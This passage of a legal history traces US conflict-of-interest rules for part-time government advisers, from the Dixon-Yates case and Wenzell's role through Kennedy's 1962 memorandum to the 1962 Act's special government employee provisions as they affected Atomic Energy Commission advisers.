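On a flight to New York on 4 February, Dixon asked Wenzell, as a personal favour, to find out what interest rate First Boston thought such a project would have to pay. Wenzell asked his colleagues at the bank and passed on their answer. He later drafted a letter for Dixon on First Boston's stationery, confirming the figure, and signed it as an officer of the bank. Dixon and Yates submitted their first proposal on 25 February and made it conditional on obtaining finance on the terms Wenzell and his colleagues had described.

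Four days later, Wenzell was at the Bureau helping to review the proposal. His first reaction was that its cost estimates were too high. Analysts from TVA and the Commission agreed, and calculated that the plan would cost the government over $7 million a year more than the TVA plant it was meant to replace. Wenzell then carried messages between the government and the companies as they worked on a cheaper version. His last visit to Washington for the Bureau was on 3 April, but the sponsors kept consulting him until they finished their second proposal a week later. The final contract, signed in November, broadly followed that proposal. Wenzell took no part in the final negotiations, but the sponsors retained First Boston as their financial agent.

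Several people saw the conflict of interest early. Dixon's lawyer raised it around 20 February, before the first proposal went in. Wenzell told Rowland Hughes, the Bureau's assistant director, that critics might accuse him of using his government post to win business for First Boston. Hughes thought Wenzell was exaggerating, but a colleague at the Bureau thought he was "working both sides of the street". On 26 February a lawyer for First Boston advised Wenzell to end his government role at once and in writing, but he never formally resigned.

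Memphis then decided to build its own power plant, so the government no longer needed the power. President Eisenhower cancelled the project in July 1955. In November, after a long argument in Congress about Wenzell, the Commission told the sponsors that it did not consider the contract binding. Their company, Mississippi Valley Generating, sued to recover what it had spent.

### What the Court decided

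The Court of Claims awarded the company $1,867,545.56 by three votes to two. The majority accepted that no improper motive had influenced Wenzell. The dissenters argued, in an opinion reproduced in Cetient's *Mississippi Valley Generating Co. v. United States*, that a contract made in violation of a criminal statute was unenforceable even if the negotiator had meant no harm.

The Supreme Court reversed the decision on 9 January 1961. The vote was six to three, with Justices Harlan, Stewart and Whittaker dissenting, according to Ballotpedia's *United States v. Mississippi Valley Generating Co*. Chief Justice Earl Warren wrote the opinion. The case was a suit over money, not a prosecution of Wenzell, but the Court had to decide whether he had broken section 434.

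The Supreme Court held that Wenzell had transacted business as an agent of the government, because he was its key representative in the crucial early negotiations. Those talks counted as transacting business even though other people settled the final terms. The company could point out that Wenzell had taken no oath of office, had no tenure or government salary, and gave only advice, but the Court based its decision on what he had done.

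Wenzell also had a large enough interest in the deal. First Boston had no agreement with the sponsors while he was advising the Bureau, but he had good reason to expect them to hire the bank if the talks succeeded, which made him "indirectly interested" in their contracts. The bank later decided to forgo its usual fee, but by then the expectation of profit had tainted the negotiations.

The Court held that neither his superiors' approval nor whatever Wenzell believed about his own conduct excused him. It also did not matter that he shared the administration's wish for more private power. Section 434 set an objective standard and was meant to keep even honest people away from temptation. The government did not have to prove that Wenzell was corrupt or that his advice had cost it money.

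Breaking a criminal law does not automatically cancel a contract, so the Court needed a further reason to release the government from this one. It reasoned that the statute could protect the public fully only if the government could refuse to honor a contract tainted by a conflict of interest. The penalty in section 434, a fine of up to $2,000 or two years in prison, would punish the adviser but leave the government bound by the contract. The Court added that corruption in such deals is inherently hard to detect, so it would refuse to enforce the contract even if the other party appeared entirely innocent. The company could not recover the value of its work either, because the government had received nothing tangible from it.

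This rule was hard on companies, which cannot choose who represents the government in negotiations. It was especially hard here because senior officials at the Bureau had recruited Wenzell and knew most of what he was doing. But the Dixon-Yates sponsors deserve little sympathy, because their own lawyer had spotted the conflict almost nine months before they signed, and Dixon himself had asked Wenzell for the bank's figures.

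### What the ruling meant for atomic advisers

Wenzell worked for the Bureau of the Budget, so the Commission's exemption did not apply to him. Even if it had, it would not have protected him, because section 163 gave no exemption from section 434. The Court had now made clear that an unpaid, part-time consultant could violate section 434, and that his superiors could not excuse the violation.

It was less clear how far this applied to committee work. Recommending more money for university research, as a GAC member might, was very different from negotiating a contract for his own university. The 1948 accelerator decision came closer to a conflict, because Rabi sat on the board of Brookhaven's operator. But the committee only made a recommendation, and the operator was a non-profit corporation, whereas Wenzell had met with the other side and worked on the figures.

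An adviser's employer now had its own reason to be careful. If the adviser helped the Commission negotiate a contract with his company, the courts could refuse to make the government pay, even for work the company had already done.

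## How scientists' double roles led to the 1962 reform

Lawyers started the campaign to replace the old conflict-of-interest statutes, and the government's scientific advisers later made it urgent. A ten-member committee of the Association of the Bar of the City of New York studied the statutes for more than two years and released its findings on 23 February 1960. Harvard University Press published the full study as *Conflict of interest and federal service* (1960).

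On the day of the release, Senator Jacob Javits of New York introduced a bill that the committee had drafted. He had the bill and the committee's summary printed in the Congressional Record with his speech (Javits, 1960, *Executive Conflict of Interest Act of 1960*).

The bar committee gave equal weight to keeping officials honest and letting the government recruit the people it needed. It thought the old laws failed at both. They dealt mostly with claims and contracts, although licences, grants and rulings had become much more important. They also applied in full to an adviser who served for a few days. As a result, some people refused to serve, and some who did serve ignored the law, knowingly or not. Congress had responded with a series of special exemptions, and the committee proposed to repeal fourteen, including the Atomic Energy Commission's.

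The evidence that the law was driving advisers away was fairly weak. The committee admitted that it could offer only approximations, and it thought lawyers were the worst affected of the part-time advisers. All ten of its members were lawyers, so they knew the problem well and their profession stood to gain from a solution. One of them, Everett Hollis, had been the Commission's general counsel and now worked for General Electric, which ran Hanford. But the committee's bill would have tightened the rules in several places, so it does not look like a favour to contractors.

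The study covered only economic interests. It acknowledged that an official might be torn between his duty and his loyalty to a church or college, but argued that the law could not regulate such feelings. The reform therefore excluded a scientist's attachment to his own line of research from the start.

### The Javits bill

The bill created a category of "intermittent" employee, someone who had worked for the government on no more than 52 of the previous 365 days. The President could raise the limit to 130 days for a particular person if he published his reasons. Members of the General Advisory Committee (GAC), who met about 11 to 16 days a year, would have qualified.

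An intermittent government employee could be paid to help his outside employer deal with the government. The main exceptions were matters he had taken part in as an official or had been responsible for in the previous two years. A company executive on a Commission board could therefore have negotiated his firm's contract with the Commission, provided he had not worked on that contract as an adviser. The existing exemption did not protect him if he did this.

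The bill was stricter about advice to the government. Nobody, intermittent or not, could take part in a matter in which his employer had a direct and substantial economic interest. Giving advice counted as taking part. The rule covered non-profit institutions and their trustees, so it would probably have kept I. I. Rabi out of the 1948 discussion of an accelerator for Brookhaven, because he sat on the board of the laboratory's operator.

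Javits urged Senate leaders to act before another scandal forced them to. Congress had still not changed the law when John F. Kennedy became President eleven months later.

### Kennedy's proposals and the House bill

Immediately after his inauguration, Kennedy asked the retired judge Calvert Magruder and the law professors Jefferson Fordham and Bayless Manning to review the statutes. He based his proposals largely on their work and on earlier studies, including the bar association's. In *Special Message to the Congress on Conflict-of-Interest Legislation*, Kennedy (1961) argued that the law was too strict in some cases and too loose in others. Read literally, it made it a crime for a postal clerk to help his mother claim a tax refund. But a Cabinet officer could press an independent agency to give a television licence to a business associate and then share the profits.

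Kennedy said the government needed hundreds of occasional consultants and part-time experts. He proposed to let them carry on their private business, even with the government, so long as it did not directly conflict with their public work. He complained that Congress's existing exemptions followed no common standard and that some had so many limits that they were practically useless. He did not name the Commission's exemption, but it fits the description because it did not cover paid dealings with the Commission.

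The House took up the reform in a wider bill that also rewrote the bribery laws, as the title of the House Judiciary Committee's report, *Bribery, graft, and conflicts of interest* (1961), indicates. The House passed the bill, *H.R. 8140* (1961), on 7 August. The bill introduced the term "special Government employee" for a person engaged, with or without pay, for temporary duties on no more than 130 days in any 365. It would also end the older statutory exemptions for people in the executive branch.

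The House version barred special government employees who served more than 15 days a year from taking outside pay for services in any matter pending before their own agency. This limit mattered a great deal to the Commission's advisers because GAC members served almost exactly 15 days a year. A member who served 15 days could have negotiated his university's contract with the Commission as part of his university job, provided he had not dealt with the contract as an adviser. If he served 16 days, the same negotiation would have been a crime. Congress raised the threshold to 60 days before the bill became law.

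The House version was also vague about universities. It disqualified an adviser from matters in which a "business organization" that employed him had a financial interest, and a university was not obviously a business. This wording was narrower than the Javits bill's, and it did not clearly cover the kind of conflict that had been most common on the GAC.

### Advisers talk of resigning

H.R. 8140 then went to the Senate Judiciary Committee and was still there in January 1962, when the government's scientific advisers began to worry openly. In the article filed with Houston's memorandum, John Finney of the New York Times reported that several had recently asked whether they should resign to avoid breaking the law. Many advised the government while consulting for its contractors, which a strict reading of the statutes prohibited. Senior officials also feared a conflict-of-interest scandal that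 would embarrass the administration.

Finney's sources were unnamed officials who wanted the Senate to pass the bill, so they had a reason to stress the danger. He did not identify anyone who had resigned. But the advisers' fear was reasonable after the Supreme Court's ruling on Wenzell in the Dixon-Yates case a year earlier. The administration decided it could not wait for Congress and would issue its own temporary code.

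### The memorandum of 9 February 1962

Kennedy issued the code as a memorandum to all departments and agencies. It relied on the opinion of the Attorney General, his brother Robert, that section 281's ban on outside pay applied to most part-time advisers only on the days they worked for the government.

The memorandum turned this into a procedure. When an agency appointed an adviser, it had to estimate how much of the appointment he would spend on government work. If the estimate was 40 per cent or more, equivalent to two days in every five-day week, the agency was to treat him as a government employee for the whole period, including his days at home. Below 40 per cent, he counted as an employee only on the days he worked for the government. The White House told agencies to treat members of advisory boards as employees only on days when the board met.

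A member of a Commission board could now visit a Commission office on an ordinary working day and negotiate for his employer without breaking section 281. This gave company executives much of what Congress had given university staff in 1959. The Attorney General's opinion did not bind the courts, but his department would have had to bring any prosecution.

The memorandum added conditions that the statute did not contain. An adviser was to avoid negotiating a contract or grant with the agency he advised if it was related to his advisory work. If his job required him to negotiate, or his employer could not prepare a research proposal without his technical knowledge, he needed approval from a responsible official, who had to record it. He could never take a bonus or special fee for such work on top of his normal salary.

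An adviser also had to give the agency a list of every company, research organisation and university he served as an employee, director or consultant, and every company in which he had significant holdings. He did not have to state the amounts. The agency's chief lawyer reviewed the list, and the adviser had to keep it up to date. Finney reported that agencies had not previously asked for such information.

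Some agencies acted quickly. On 11 April the President's Science Advisory Committee (1962) sent the memorandum to its consultants and asked them for their statements. The CIA's *Deputies' Meeting, 20 February 1962* (1962) records that the agency's director had asked the White House about possible conflicts on the Killian Board, a group of outside advisers on intelligence.

The memorandum did not require agencies to publish the lists or advisers to disclose how much government money their employers received. This may help explain why, in 1963, the Commission's licensing staff still could not readily tell J. B. Neilands which safety reviewers had received Commission grants or contracts.

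### Two provisions that affected atomic advisers

Section 434 kept an adviser from doing government business with his own company. Kennedy's memorandum extended the policy behind it to advice and to universities and other non-profit bodies. An adviser had to stay out of any matter in which his advice would have a "direct and predictable effect" on his employer, on a client or on a company in which he had a financial interest. In particular, he could not help evaluate contract or grant proposals that directly affected them.

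An adviser could still give general advice that favoured no particular institution. This rule would have allowed the GAC's 1947 recommendation that the Commission spend more on university research, even though most of the GAC's members worked for universities. It would not have allowed the interim medical committee's budget of the same year, because project leaders had recommended money for their own projects. The White House gave the example of university scientists advising on research grants to universities, an overlap it considered unavoidable because nobody else had the expertise. It asked agencies to take particular care to keep each of these scientists away from his own employer's contracts.

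The other provision dealt with advisers whom Congress had exempted from some of the statutes, including the Commission's committee members. Before such an adviser could take part in something that would be illegal without the exemption, the head of his agency now had to decide that his participation was consistent with the government's interests in that particular case. For example, a committee member needed this approval to give a colleague unpaid help with a claim against the Commission.

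Kennedy could not repeal an Act of Congress by memorandum, so a member who went ahead without permission would still have had a statutory defence against criminal charges. But the agency could discipline him or stop using him. The exemption had applied automatically since 1946, and now somebody had to justify each use.

The table compares the three sets of proposals and rules.

| Question | Javits bill, 1960 | House bill, 1961 | Kennedy's memorandum, 1962 |
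|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets the lighter rules? | People who work up to 52 days a year, or 130 by presidential order | People engaged for up to 130 days a year | People who work less than 40 per cent of their appointment |
| May an adviser be paid to deal with his own agency for his employer? | Yes, unless he was officially involved in the matter | The same, but never if he serves more than 15 days a year | Yes, on his own days, with approval if the subject is related to his advice |
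| Must he stay out of matters that affect his university? | Yes | Unclear | Yes |
| What happens to the Commission's exemption? | Repealed | Ended | Kept, but each use needs permission |
| Must he list his jobs and investments? | Agencies may ask about jobs | Only the relevant interest, if he wants a waiver | Yes, on appointment |

### The problem of inside information

The administration adopted the Attorney General's interpretation only after considerable legal debate, according to Finney's report in the CIA file. Some officials objected that lighter rules for part-time advisers made the underlying problem worse, because an adviser could use what he learned in Washington to help his private employer. Contractors commonly hired government advisers as consultants, partly because they knew in advance where research money was going.

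The administration tried to meet this objection with rules of conduct. An adviser could not use information unavailable outside the government to give a special benefit to his employer or a company in which he had an interest, or to speculate in the shares of companies doing government work in his field. If a company offered him a consultancy and he had reason to think it wanted inside information, he had to refuse the offer or give up his government post.

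The White House also asked agencies to make the same information available to every firm in an industry and to avoid telling advisers more than they needed to know. This was probably the most useful part of its response, because it reduced an adviser's advantage without relying on his discretion. The Commission had already begun to share information more widely with industry through its permits and seminars. Isaac Harter's use of an atomic process to improve his company's steel casting would have been hard to reconcile with the new rules.

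The critics still had a point, because an agency could check a list of employers but could hardly tell whether a remark over lunch had helped a company prepare its next proposal. The rules on inside information were administrative, so an adviser who broke them risked dismissal but did not necessarily commit a crime. A New York Times editorial mentioned rumours, without naming anyone or giving evidence, that some advisers had used their government connections to enrich themselves and their employers.

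### Directors of non-profit contractors

The memorandum covered people who advised the government, but not those who ran the private organizations that worked for it. Within days, Finney reported that a House Armed Services subcommittee under Edward Hébert of Louisiana was investigating the directors of non-profit research corporations that served the Defense Department. These corporations included RAND, which had received about $13.9 million from the department in the previous fiscal year, and MITRE, which had received about $22.8 million.

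These corporations reviewed research proposals and managed technical projects that industry carried out. Their views could help decide which company won a contract, but they were legally private, so the conflict-of-interest statutes did not apply to their directors. In his questionnaire, Hébert asked whether directors had owned or traded securities in military contractors while serving on the boards, and whether the lawyers among them or their firms represented such contractors. One of these directors was Charles Coolidge, who chaired MITRE's board and had sat on the bar association's committee.

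The questionnaire was an inquiry into a possible conflict, not a finding that anyone had profited. At least one corporation, Aerospace, which managed missile projects for the Air Force, made its trustees promise not to pass information obtained through their position to any company. Defenders of the non-profits, including Air & Space Forces Magazine, replied that the government had created the non-profits to obtain talent and objectivity, and that no congressional committee had proposed a better way to get either.

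The Commission had a similar arrangement at Brookhaven, where Rabi and Lee DuBridge had sat on the non-profit operator's board while serving on the GAC. The new code applied to such men in their role as government advisers, but not as directors of a contractor. The Javits bill had called for a study of whether to extend the rules to contractors and their staff.

### The Bell report and the new law

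Kennedy had already ordered a broader review of research contracting, led by David Bell, director of the Bureau of the Budget. The heads of the main research agencies took part, including the Commission's chairman, Glenn Seaborg, who had once both advised the Commission and worked for one of its contractors. The Senate printed the result as the Bureau's *Report to the President on Government contracting for research and development* (1962).

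The report dealt with conflicts of interest among contractors, as well as when to contract work out and how to strengthen the government's own laboratories. Kennedy (1962), in *Letter to the President of the Senate and to the Speaker*, endorsed the report and said that federal research would have to keep relying heavily on outside institutions. In 1962 the government spent $10.3 billion on research and development, and outside organisations administered 80 per cent of the money, according to the GAO's *Need for Improved Guidelines in Contracting for Research With Government-Sponsored Nonprofit Contractors* (1969). Because outside organisations handled so much of the money, many of the best advisers were bound to come from contractors.

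The alternative was to hire more scientists full time, but government salaries were too low. The heads of the Defense Department, the Commission and the space agency urged Congress to raise pay, especially in the higher grades. The New York Times had made the same argument in February, when it called the memorandum a stopgap. Kennedy approved a pay reform on 11 October 1962, though it capped the top civil service grade at $20,000.

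President Kennedy approved H.R. 8140 twelve days later, more than a year after the House had first passed it. According to a JFK Library summary, one aim of the Act was to make it easier to recruit skilled temporary staff, because the old law would have made many of them give up their private work even for a short government job. The Act also extended the restrictions on ordinary officials to a wider range of government business.

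For advisers, the Justice Department issued an interpretation of the new Act in January 1963, and Kennedy replaced his memorandum with a revised version on 2 May. Congress continued to examine contractors separately, and the House Committee on Government Operations published *Avoiding conflicts of Interest in defense contracting and employment* in November 1963.

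## What the special government employee rules allowed and forbade

The U.S. Congress's *Public Law 87-849* (1962) put five new sections in the criminal code in place of the five that had troubled the Commission's advisers. It took effect on 21 January 1963, ninety days after Kennedy signed it. Sections 203 and 205 limited how an official could help outsiders deal with the government. Section 207 covered former officials, section 208 covered official work that affected a person's own finances or employer, and section 209 covered outside pay for government service.

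Sections 203, 205 and 209 were less strict for part-time advisers, but sections 207 and 208 applied to them in full. Section 208 covered the situation that had come up most often on the Commission's committees, in which a member's advice affected his own university or company.

Attorney General Robert Kennedy sent agencies a long analysis of the Act on 28 January. He predicted that the lighter rules for part-time experts, once widely understood, would lead to "a significant expansion of the pool of talent". The U.S. Code's *Bribery of public officials and witnesses* reprints the analysis as a note.

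### Who counted as a special government employee

Section 202 kept the House bill's definition of a special government employee, including the limit of 130 days' service in any 365. That is half of the 260 weekdays in a year. The days could be consecutive or scattered. Because the limit applied to any 365 days rather than a calendar year, an agency could not avoid it by planning to use an adviser for 120 days at the end of one year and another 120 at the start of the next.

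Whether an adviser counted as a special government employee depended on how long the agency expected to need the person, according to the Office of Legal Counsel's *Days of Service by Special Government Employees* (2007). If the agency honestly underestimated, the adviser presumably did not become a regular employee on the 131st day, though the agency could hardly have made the same estimate the next year.

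General Advisory Committee (GAC) meetings were short enough that members stayed well within the limit. C. Rogers McCullough would have exceeded it during his months as the Commission's deputy director for hazards evaluation in 1956–57.

The definition covered only people who held a government appointment. According to the Office of Government Ethics, which oversees the executive branch's ethics rules, these rules generally do not apply to independent contractors, and not every member of an advisory committee is a special government employee. The rules did not cover a General Electric engineer who told the Commission how to design its next plutonium plant as part of the company's contract to run Hanford, though he might have had far more influence than a professor who sat on a committee in Washington for two days.

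Staff of contractors' laboratories could serve as special government employees. The GAO, Congress's auditor, found that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had appointed full-time national laboratory employees to two advisory committees on this basis.

### Acting for an employer

Section 205 barred a regular official from acting as agent or attorney for anyone else before an agency or a court if the United States had a direct and substantial interest in the matter, whether or not he was paid. Section 203 also forbade him to take pay for such services before an agency. The Attorney General thought section 205 made section 203 almost redundant for executive officials.

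For special government employees, Congress limited these bans to a "particular matter involving a specific party or parties", such as a contract, a grant or a licence application. An adviser could not act for his employer in such a matter if he had ever "participated personally and substantially" in it for the government. Giving advice or making a recommendation counted as participation.

An adviser who had served an agency for more than 60 days in the preceding 365 faced a wider ban. He could not act for anyone in any such matter pending in that agency, even if he had never dealt with it as an adviser. The 365 days were counted back from the day he acted, so an adviser who reached his seventieth day of service in September could lawfully have negotiated with the agency in March, when he had served only twenty.

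Company executives gained the most from this change. An executive might spend twelve days a year on a Commission board that dealt with uranium mining while his company sought a reactor licence. Under the old exemption, he risked prosecution if he presented the application as part of his paid job. Under the new rules, he could present it as long as he had not advised the Commission about it. A member of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards had to be more careful, because his committee reviewed every application for a power reactor. He could speak for his company's reactor only if he had kept out of the committee's work on it.

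The 1962 Act would also have helped Enrico Fermi by letting him press his patent claim while he sat on the GAC, since he served far fewer than 60 days a year and, as far as anyone knows, never advised the Commission on the claim. He would still have had to stay out of any official discussion of what the patent was worth.

Section 203 of the Act also punished anyone who knowingly paid an official for forbidden services, which the old section 281 had not done. The maximum penalty for either the payer or the official was a $10,000 fine or two years in prison, and a conviction disqualified a person from federal office.

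The rules made a few exceptions for personal loyalties. An official could represent a parent, spouse or child in a matter he had not worked on, if the person responsible for his appointment agreed. He could also act without pay for someone facing disciplinary or loyalty proceedings, if this was consistent with his duties. The commission investigated many of its scientists, so members of its committees might well have wanted to help a colleague in that way.

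### After an adviser left

Section 207 replaced the old two-year ban on representing claimants with a lifetime ban, and extended it from claims to all matters involving specific parties. A physicist who had advised the Commission on a reactor contract could never represent the builder in a dispute over that contract.

The Attorney General explained that section 207 forbade a former official from acting as someone's agent or attorney but did not forbid helping behind the scenes. An official who had helped negotiate a contract could join the company at once and do technical work on that contract in its plant. The House Judiciary Committee had deliberately struck the words "aid or assist" from the bill. Scientists who moved to contractors mostly wanted to do technical work, so the ban left them free to do most of their new jobs.

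General policy did not count as a matter involving specific parties, so someone who had helped write standards for choosing reactor sites could later represent a company applying under them.

Section 207 also imposed a one-year ban on appearing before the government about matters that had been under a person's "official responsibility". The ban rarely affected advisers, because official responsibility meant the authority to approve, disapprove or direct government action, which advisers usually didn't have.

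While an adviser was serving, his business partner could not represent anyone in a matter on which the adviser had worked, even if it was a general rule that named no particular company. The adviser himself faced no such limit on general rules, a discrepancy that Berg (1989) noted in a later version of the provision in *Conflict-of-Interest Requirements for Members of Federal Advisory Committees*. Few professors had business partners, but lawyers and consulting engineers often did.

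### Advice that affected an employer

Section 208 forbade an adviser, in his work for the government, to take part personally and substantially in any particular matter in which he knew he had a financial interest. The same applied if the interest belonged to his spouse, his minor child, his business partner, an organisation he served as an officer, director, trustee, partner or employee, or anyone with whom he was negotiating for a job or had already arranged one.

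Section 208 replaced section 434, which was much narrower, and it was doubtful whether the old section applied to universities. Section 208 explicitly covered recommendations and advice. It also used the word "organization", which the Attorney General told agencies included non-profit bodies. The maximum fine rose from $2,000 to $10,000.

If the law had been in force in 1948, it would have changed the GAC's debate on accelerators for Berkeley and Brookhaven. I. I. Rabi and Lee DuBridge, as board members of Brookhaven's operator, and Glenn Seaborg, as a University of California employee, would have had to leave the discussion or obtain a waiver. It is less clear whether the same would have applied to James Conant, because his university was only one of the nine that had set up Brookhaven's operator. Without waivers, the committee would have lost a third of its members for that discussion,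 including the two who knew most about the competing machines.

Under these rules, the Commission would not necessarily have lost what Rabi and Seaborg knew. If Rabi had taken no part in the matter as an adviser, sections 203 and 205 would have let him argue Brookhaven's case to the Commission as a member of the laboratory's board. Seaborg could have done the same for Berkeley. Each would have had to choose between advocating a proposal and judging it, whereas in 1948 they did both.

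Section 208 covered only financial interests. It did not cover a scientist's attachment to his own field or to a laboratory he had left, so J. Robert Oppenheimer could have advised on Los Alamos without restriction. It also did not cover conflicts between two government posts. McCullough would have had to stay out of matters that affected Monsanto, which had given him leave, but he could still have chaired the committee that checked his own staff's work.

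An adviser with a conflict of interest could ask for a waiver. He had to describe the matter and fully disclose the interest to the official responsible for his appointment. Before he could take part, that official had to find in writing that the interest was "not so substantial as to be deemed likely to affect the integrity" of the adviser's services. An agency could also publish a general rule exempting a class of small or remote interests.

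Section 434 had no provision for waiving a conflict of interest. Under the new law, Adolphe Wenzell's superiors in the Dixon-Yates case could have excused his conflict in writing, but only if they found that his bank's stake in a $100 million power plant was too small to influence him.

The waiver test depended on the size of the interest, not on how badly the government needed the adviser. This was a strange omission from a law meant to help recruit scarce experts. If the only three people in the country who understood a reactor design all worked for companies that wanted to build it, then under section 208 the Commission could not lawfully use them as government advisers on the contract unless it could call their employers' interests insubstantial.

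The other weakness was that the official who granted a waiver had also appointed the adviser, and so had good reason to want him to take part. The Commission filled this role for the safeguards committee, but the President appointed the members of the GAC, so on a literal reading only he could have granted them waivers.

Berg studied the rules on behalf of the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that recommends improvements in how agencies work. He called section 208 the main trouble spot for committee members. He thought the limits on acting for others were narrow and required nothing of lawyers beyond what common sense and their professional ethics already required.

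### Certifications for contracts and for scientists

Two provisions let an agency head lift some of these bans in the national interest. Both required a written certification published in the Federal Register, the government's official journal.

Section 205 contained an exception for people still serving. It let a special government employee act for someone else "in the performance of work under" a federal grant or contract if the head of the agency concerned with that grant or contract certified that the national interest required it. The exception suited laboratories, though its wording did not mention science. Suppose an adviser past his sixtieth day of service ran a university experiment for the Commission, and the equipment failed. Without a certification, he could not ask the Commission on the university's behalf to change the contract work, even if he were the only person able to explain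 the fault.

The phrase "performance of work" fits an existing project better than a negotiation for a new one, so a certification probably would not have let him negotiate next year's contract. A certification was also harder to get than the unpublished approval that had been enough under Kennedy's February 1962 memorandum.

Section 207 contained the other exemption, for former officials "with outstanding scientific or technological qualifications". It lifted both the lifetime and the one-year bans in a scientific or technological matter if the agency head certified that the national interest "would be served", which is an easier standard to meet than necessity. A physicist who had advised the Commission on a reactor contract and then joined the builder could, with a certification, return to discuss a technical problem in the contract. The company's lawyer, if he had worked on the same contract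 for the Commission, could not get a certification unless he also had outstanding scientific or technological qualifications.

Neither certification affected section 208. An agency head could certify that the national interest required a scientist to represent his university, but the certification did not allow him to advise the government on the university's contract.

### A laboratory director at 20, 70 and 140 days

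Suppose a university runs a laboratory for the Commission and employs the laboratory's director. The Commission appoints the director to an advisory board and pays a daily fee. The director has never advised the government on the university's contracts and has no waiver or certification. The table shows what the 1962 Act allowed after 20 and 70 days of service in the past year, and under an appointment the Commission expected to take 140 days.

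| Question | 20 days | 70 days | 140 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the director's status? | Special government employee | Special government employee | Regular employee |
| May the director negotiate the university's contract with the Commission? | Yes | No | No |
| May the director negotiate its contract with the Navy? | Yes | Yes | No |
| May the director advise the Commission on the laboratory's budget? | No | No | No |
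| May the director advise on general policy? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| May the director draw a university salary? | Yes, even for days spent advising | Yes, even for days spent advising | Yes, but not as pay for government work |

At 20 days the director can negotiate the contract because neither ban in sections 203 and 205 applies. At 70 days the director cannot, simply because the contract is pending in the agency where the director serves. The Office of Government Ethics' *Applicability of Conflict of Interest Statutes to Special Government Employees* (1984) describes a real case of this kind, in which a lawyer who had served more than 60 days no longer qualified for the most lenient version of sections 203 and 205 but was still a special government employee, so section 209 did not apply to him. At 140 days the director cannot represent the university before any agency, paid or unpaid. The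 certification for contract work is not available either, because Congress limited it to special government employees.

Section 208 makes no allowance for short service, so even a scientist who advised the Commission for only a few days a year needed a waiver to advise on the budget of a laboratory run by the scientist's own university. The university had a financial interest in that budget even if it took no fee for running the laboratory, because the statute does not require a profit and the budget paid for salaries, equipment and overheads that the university would otherwise have had to fund or do without. A waiver would be hard to justify for someone whose own laboratory was at stake.

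Even with a waiver, advising on the budget would count as taking part in the contract if the budget was part of the contract talks. The director could then no longer negotiate that contract for the university, even with only 20 days of service, and the ban would continue for life after the director left the board.

The table simplifies how the rules apply to general policy. Advice on whether the Commission should put more effort into basic physics is not about a particular matter, even though a physics laboratory might benefit. But section 208, unlike sections 203 and 205, does not require that the matter involve specific parties. Berg quotes a 1978 Justice Department opinion that applied section 208 to general rules and committee deliberations if they could have a "direct and predictable effect" on the adviser's firm, even when they would affect every similar firm in the same way. On that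 reading, the director should stay out of a discussion of how much overhead the Commission will pay all its university contractors.

Under the first two appointments, the university can keep paying the director's salary, because section 209 exempts special government employees. At 140 days, the university can still pay for work done at the university, but not for the days the director spends working for the government. Section 209 also exempts anyone who serves the government without pay, so the director could give up the Commission's daily fee and keep a full university salary.

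### Looser on representation, tighter on recusal

The next table compares the old and new statutes for a part-time adviser who had no special exemption.

| Activity | Before 1963 | Under the 1962 Act |
|---|---|---|
| Paid dealings with an agency for an employer | Forbidden; from early 1962 the Attorney General read this to mean only on days of government work | Forbidden only in matters the adviser worked on, and in the adviser's own agency after 60 days |
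| Unpaid help with someone's claim | Forbidden | Allowed if the adviser does not act as agent or attorney |
| Representing others after leaving | Forbidden for two years in claims the adviser had worked on | Forbidden for life in any matter involving specific parties that the adviser worked on |
| Official work affecting an employer | Could not transact business with a company in which the adviser had an interest | Cannot even advise on a particular matter that affects the finances of an employer, including a university |
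| Outside salary for government service | Forbidden | Allowed |

Congress had thus moved the main restriction from an adviser's outside work to his advice. This was sensible for the Commission, because officials know whose interests a professor represents when he negotiates openly for his university, but they can't tell whose interests are behind a unanimous committee letter.

### The end of the atomic exemption

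Members of the Commission's committees had their own exemption in section 163 of the Atomic Energy Act, so the reform affected them differently. The U.S. Code still prints this exemption, which can make it seem to have survived. The Code's *Acts affecting a personal financial interest* adds to the confusion with a short note under section 207, printed just before section 208. The note describes exemptions from the old section 284 as exemptions from the new section 207 and refers the reader elsewhere for the details.

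Section 2 of the 1962 Act (reproduced in the "Exemptions" note under section 203) carried the old exemptions over to the new sections, but not for officers and employees of the executive branch, independent agencies or the District of Columbia, "as to whom they are no longer applicable". The Commission was an independent agency, so its committee members lost their exemption. The Attorney General reached the same conclusion about all such posts and dated the change to 21 January 1963.

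An executive on a Commission committee lost very little, because the exemption had never covered his paid dealings with the Commission and he was now freer to represent his company there. Scientists whom the Commission hired individually as consultants also lost very little, since the exemption had never applied to them.

Since 1959 the statute had let a professor on the GAC negotiate his university's contract with the Commission as part of his job, even if he had advised the Commission on that contract. Under the new rules, doing both would be a crime. He also came under the lifetime ban after he left the GAC. In practice he could avoid most of these restrictions by not advising the Commission on his university's business, which section 208 required anyway.

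The new law kept the protection the government had won in the Dixon-Yates case. Section 218 allowed the President, or an agency head under presidential regulations, to cancel a contract after a final conviction for bribery or a conflict of interest. Nobody had been convicted over Dixon-Yates, and the Attorney General thought the courts could still refuse to enforce such a contract without a conviction. A contractor therefore had reason to check what its own people did on the Commission's committees.

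### How the Commission applied the law

On the day the Act took effect, Kennedy (1963), in *Memorandum on Conflicts of Interest and Ethical Standards of Conduct*, told every agency to revise its rules to make "full use" of the new provisions for hiring outside experts, with proper safeguards. He asked for two copies of the revised rules by 11 March and a statement of how the agency would remind its employees of them.

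President Kennedy issued his revised memorandum on advisers, *Preventing conflicts of interest on part of special Government employees* (1963), on 2 May. Its title used the category that Congress had just created. In May 1965 President Johnson issued *Executive Order 11222* (1965), which had a separate part on standards of conduct for special government employees.

The Department of Health, Education, and Welfare's *Standards of Conduct* (1969) shows how an agency could put such rules into practice. The department told employees to stay out of matters that affected an outside organisation they were connected with, "profit or nonprofit". An employee who thought his interest was too small to matter had to ask for approval each time a relevant matter came up, though shares in a widely diversified mutual fund did not count. Special government employees had their own rules, which included a procedure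 for requesting waivers and a confidential form for listing their jobs and financial interests.

There is less evidence of what the Atomic Energy Commission did. Minutes of an AEC meeting, apparently from May 1966, include an item headed "Possible Conflict of Interest". James Ramey, by then a Commissioner, had asked about the subject. The general manager reported that the Commission's lawyers were going over the new conflict-of-interest regulations with employees. These were probably the rules that followed Johnson's order. The Commissioners asked for notice before the staff took any case to the Justice Department.

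The item is brief, names nobody, and concerns employees in general rather than advisers. But it suggests that the staff thought some cases might be serious enough for the Justice Department. The Commissioners may have made their request out of ordinary caution about a possible prosecution, or because they wanted to settle awkward cases privately. Either motive would be consistent with the agency's earlier experience with the department, which had already given it one awkward answer, over Fermi's patent.

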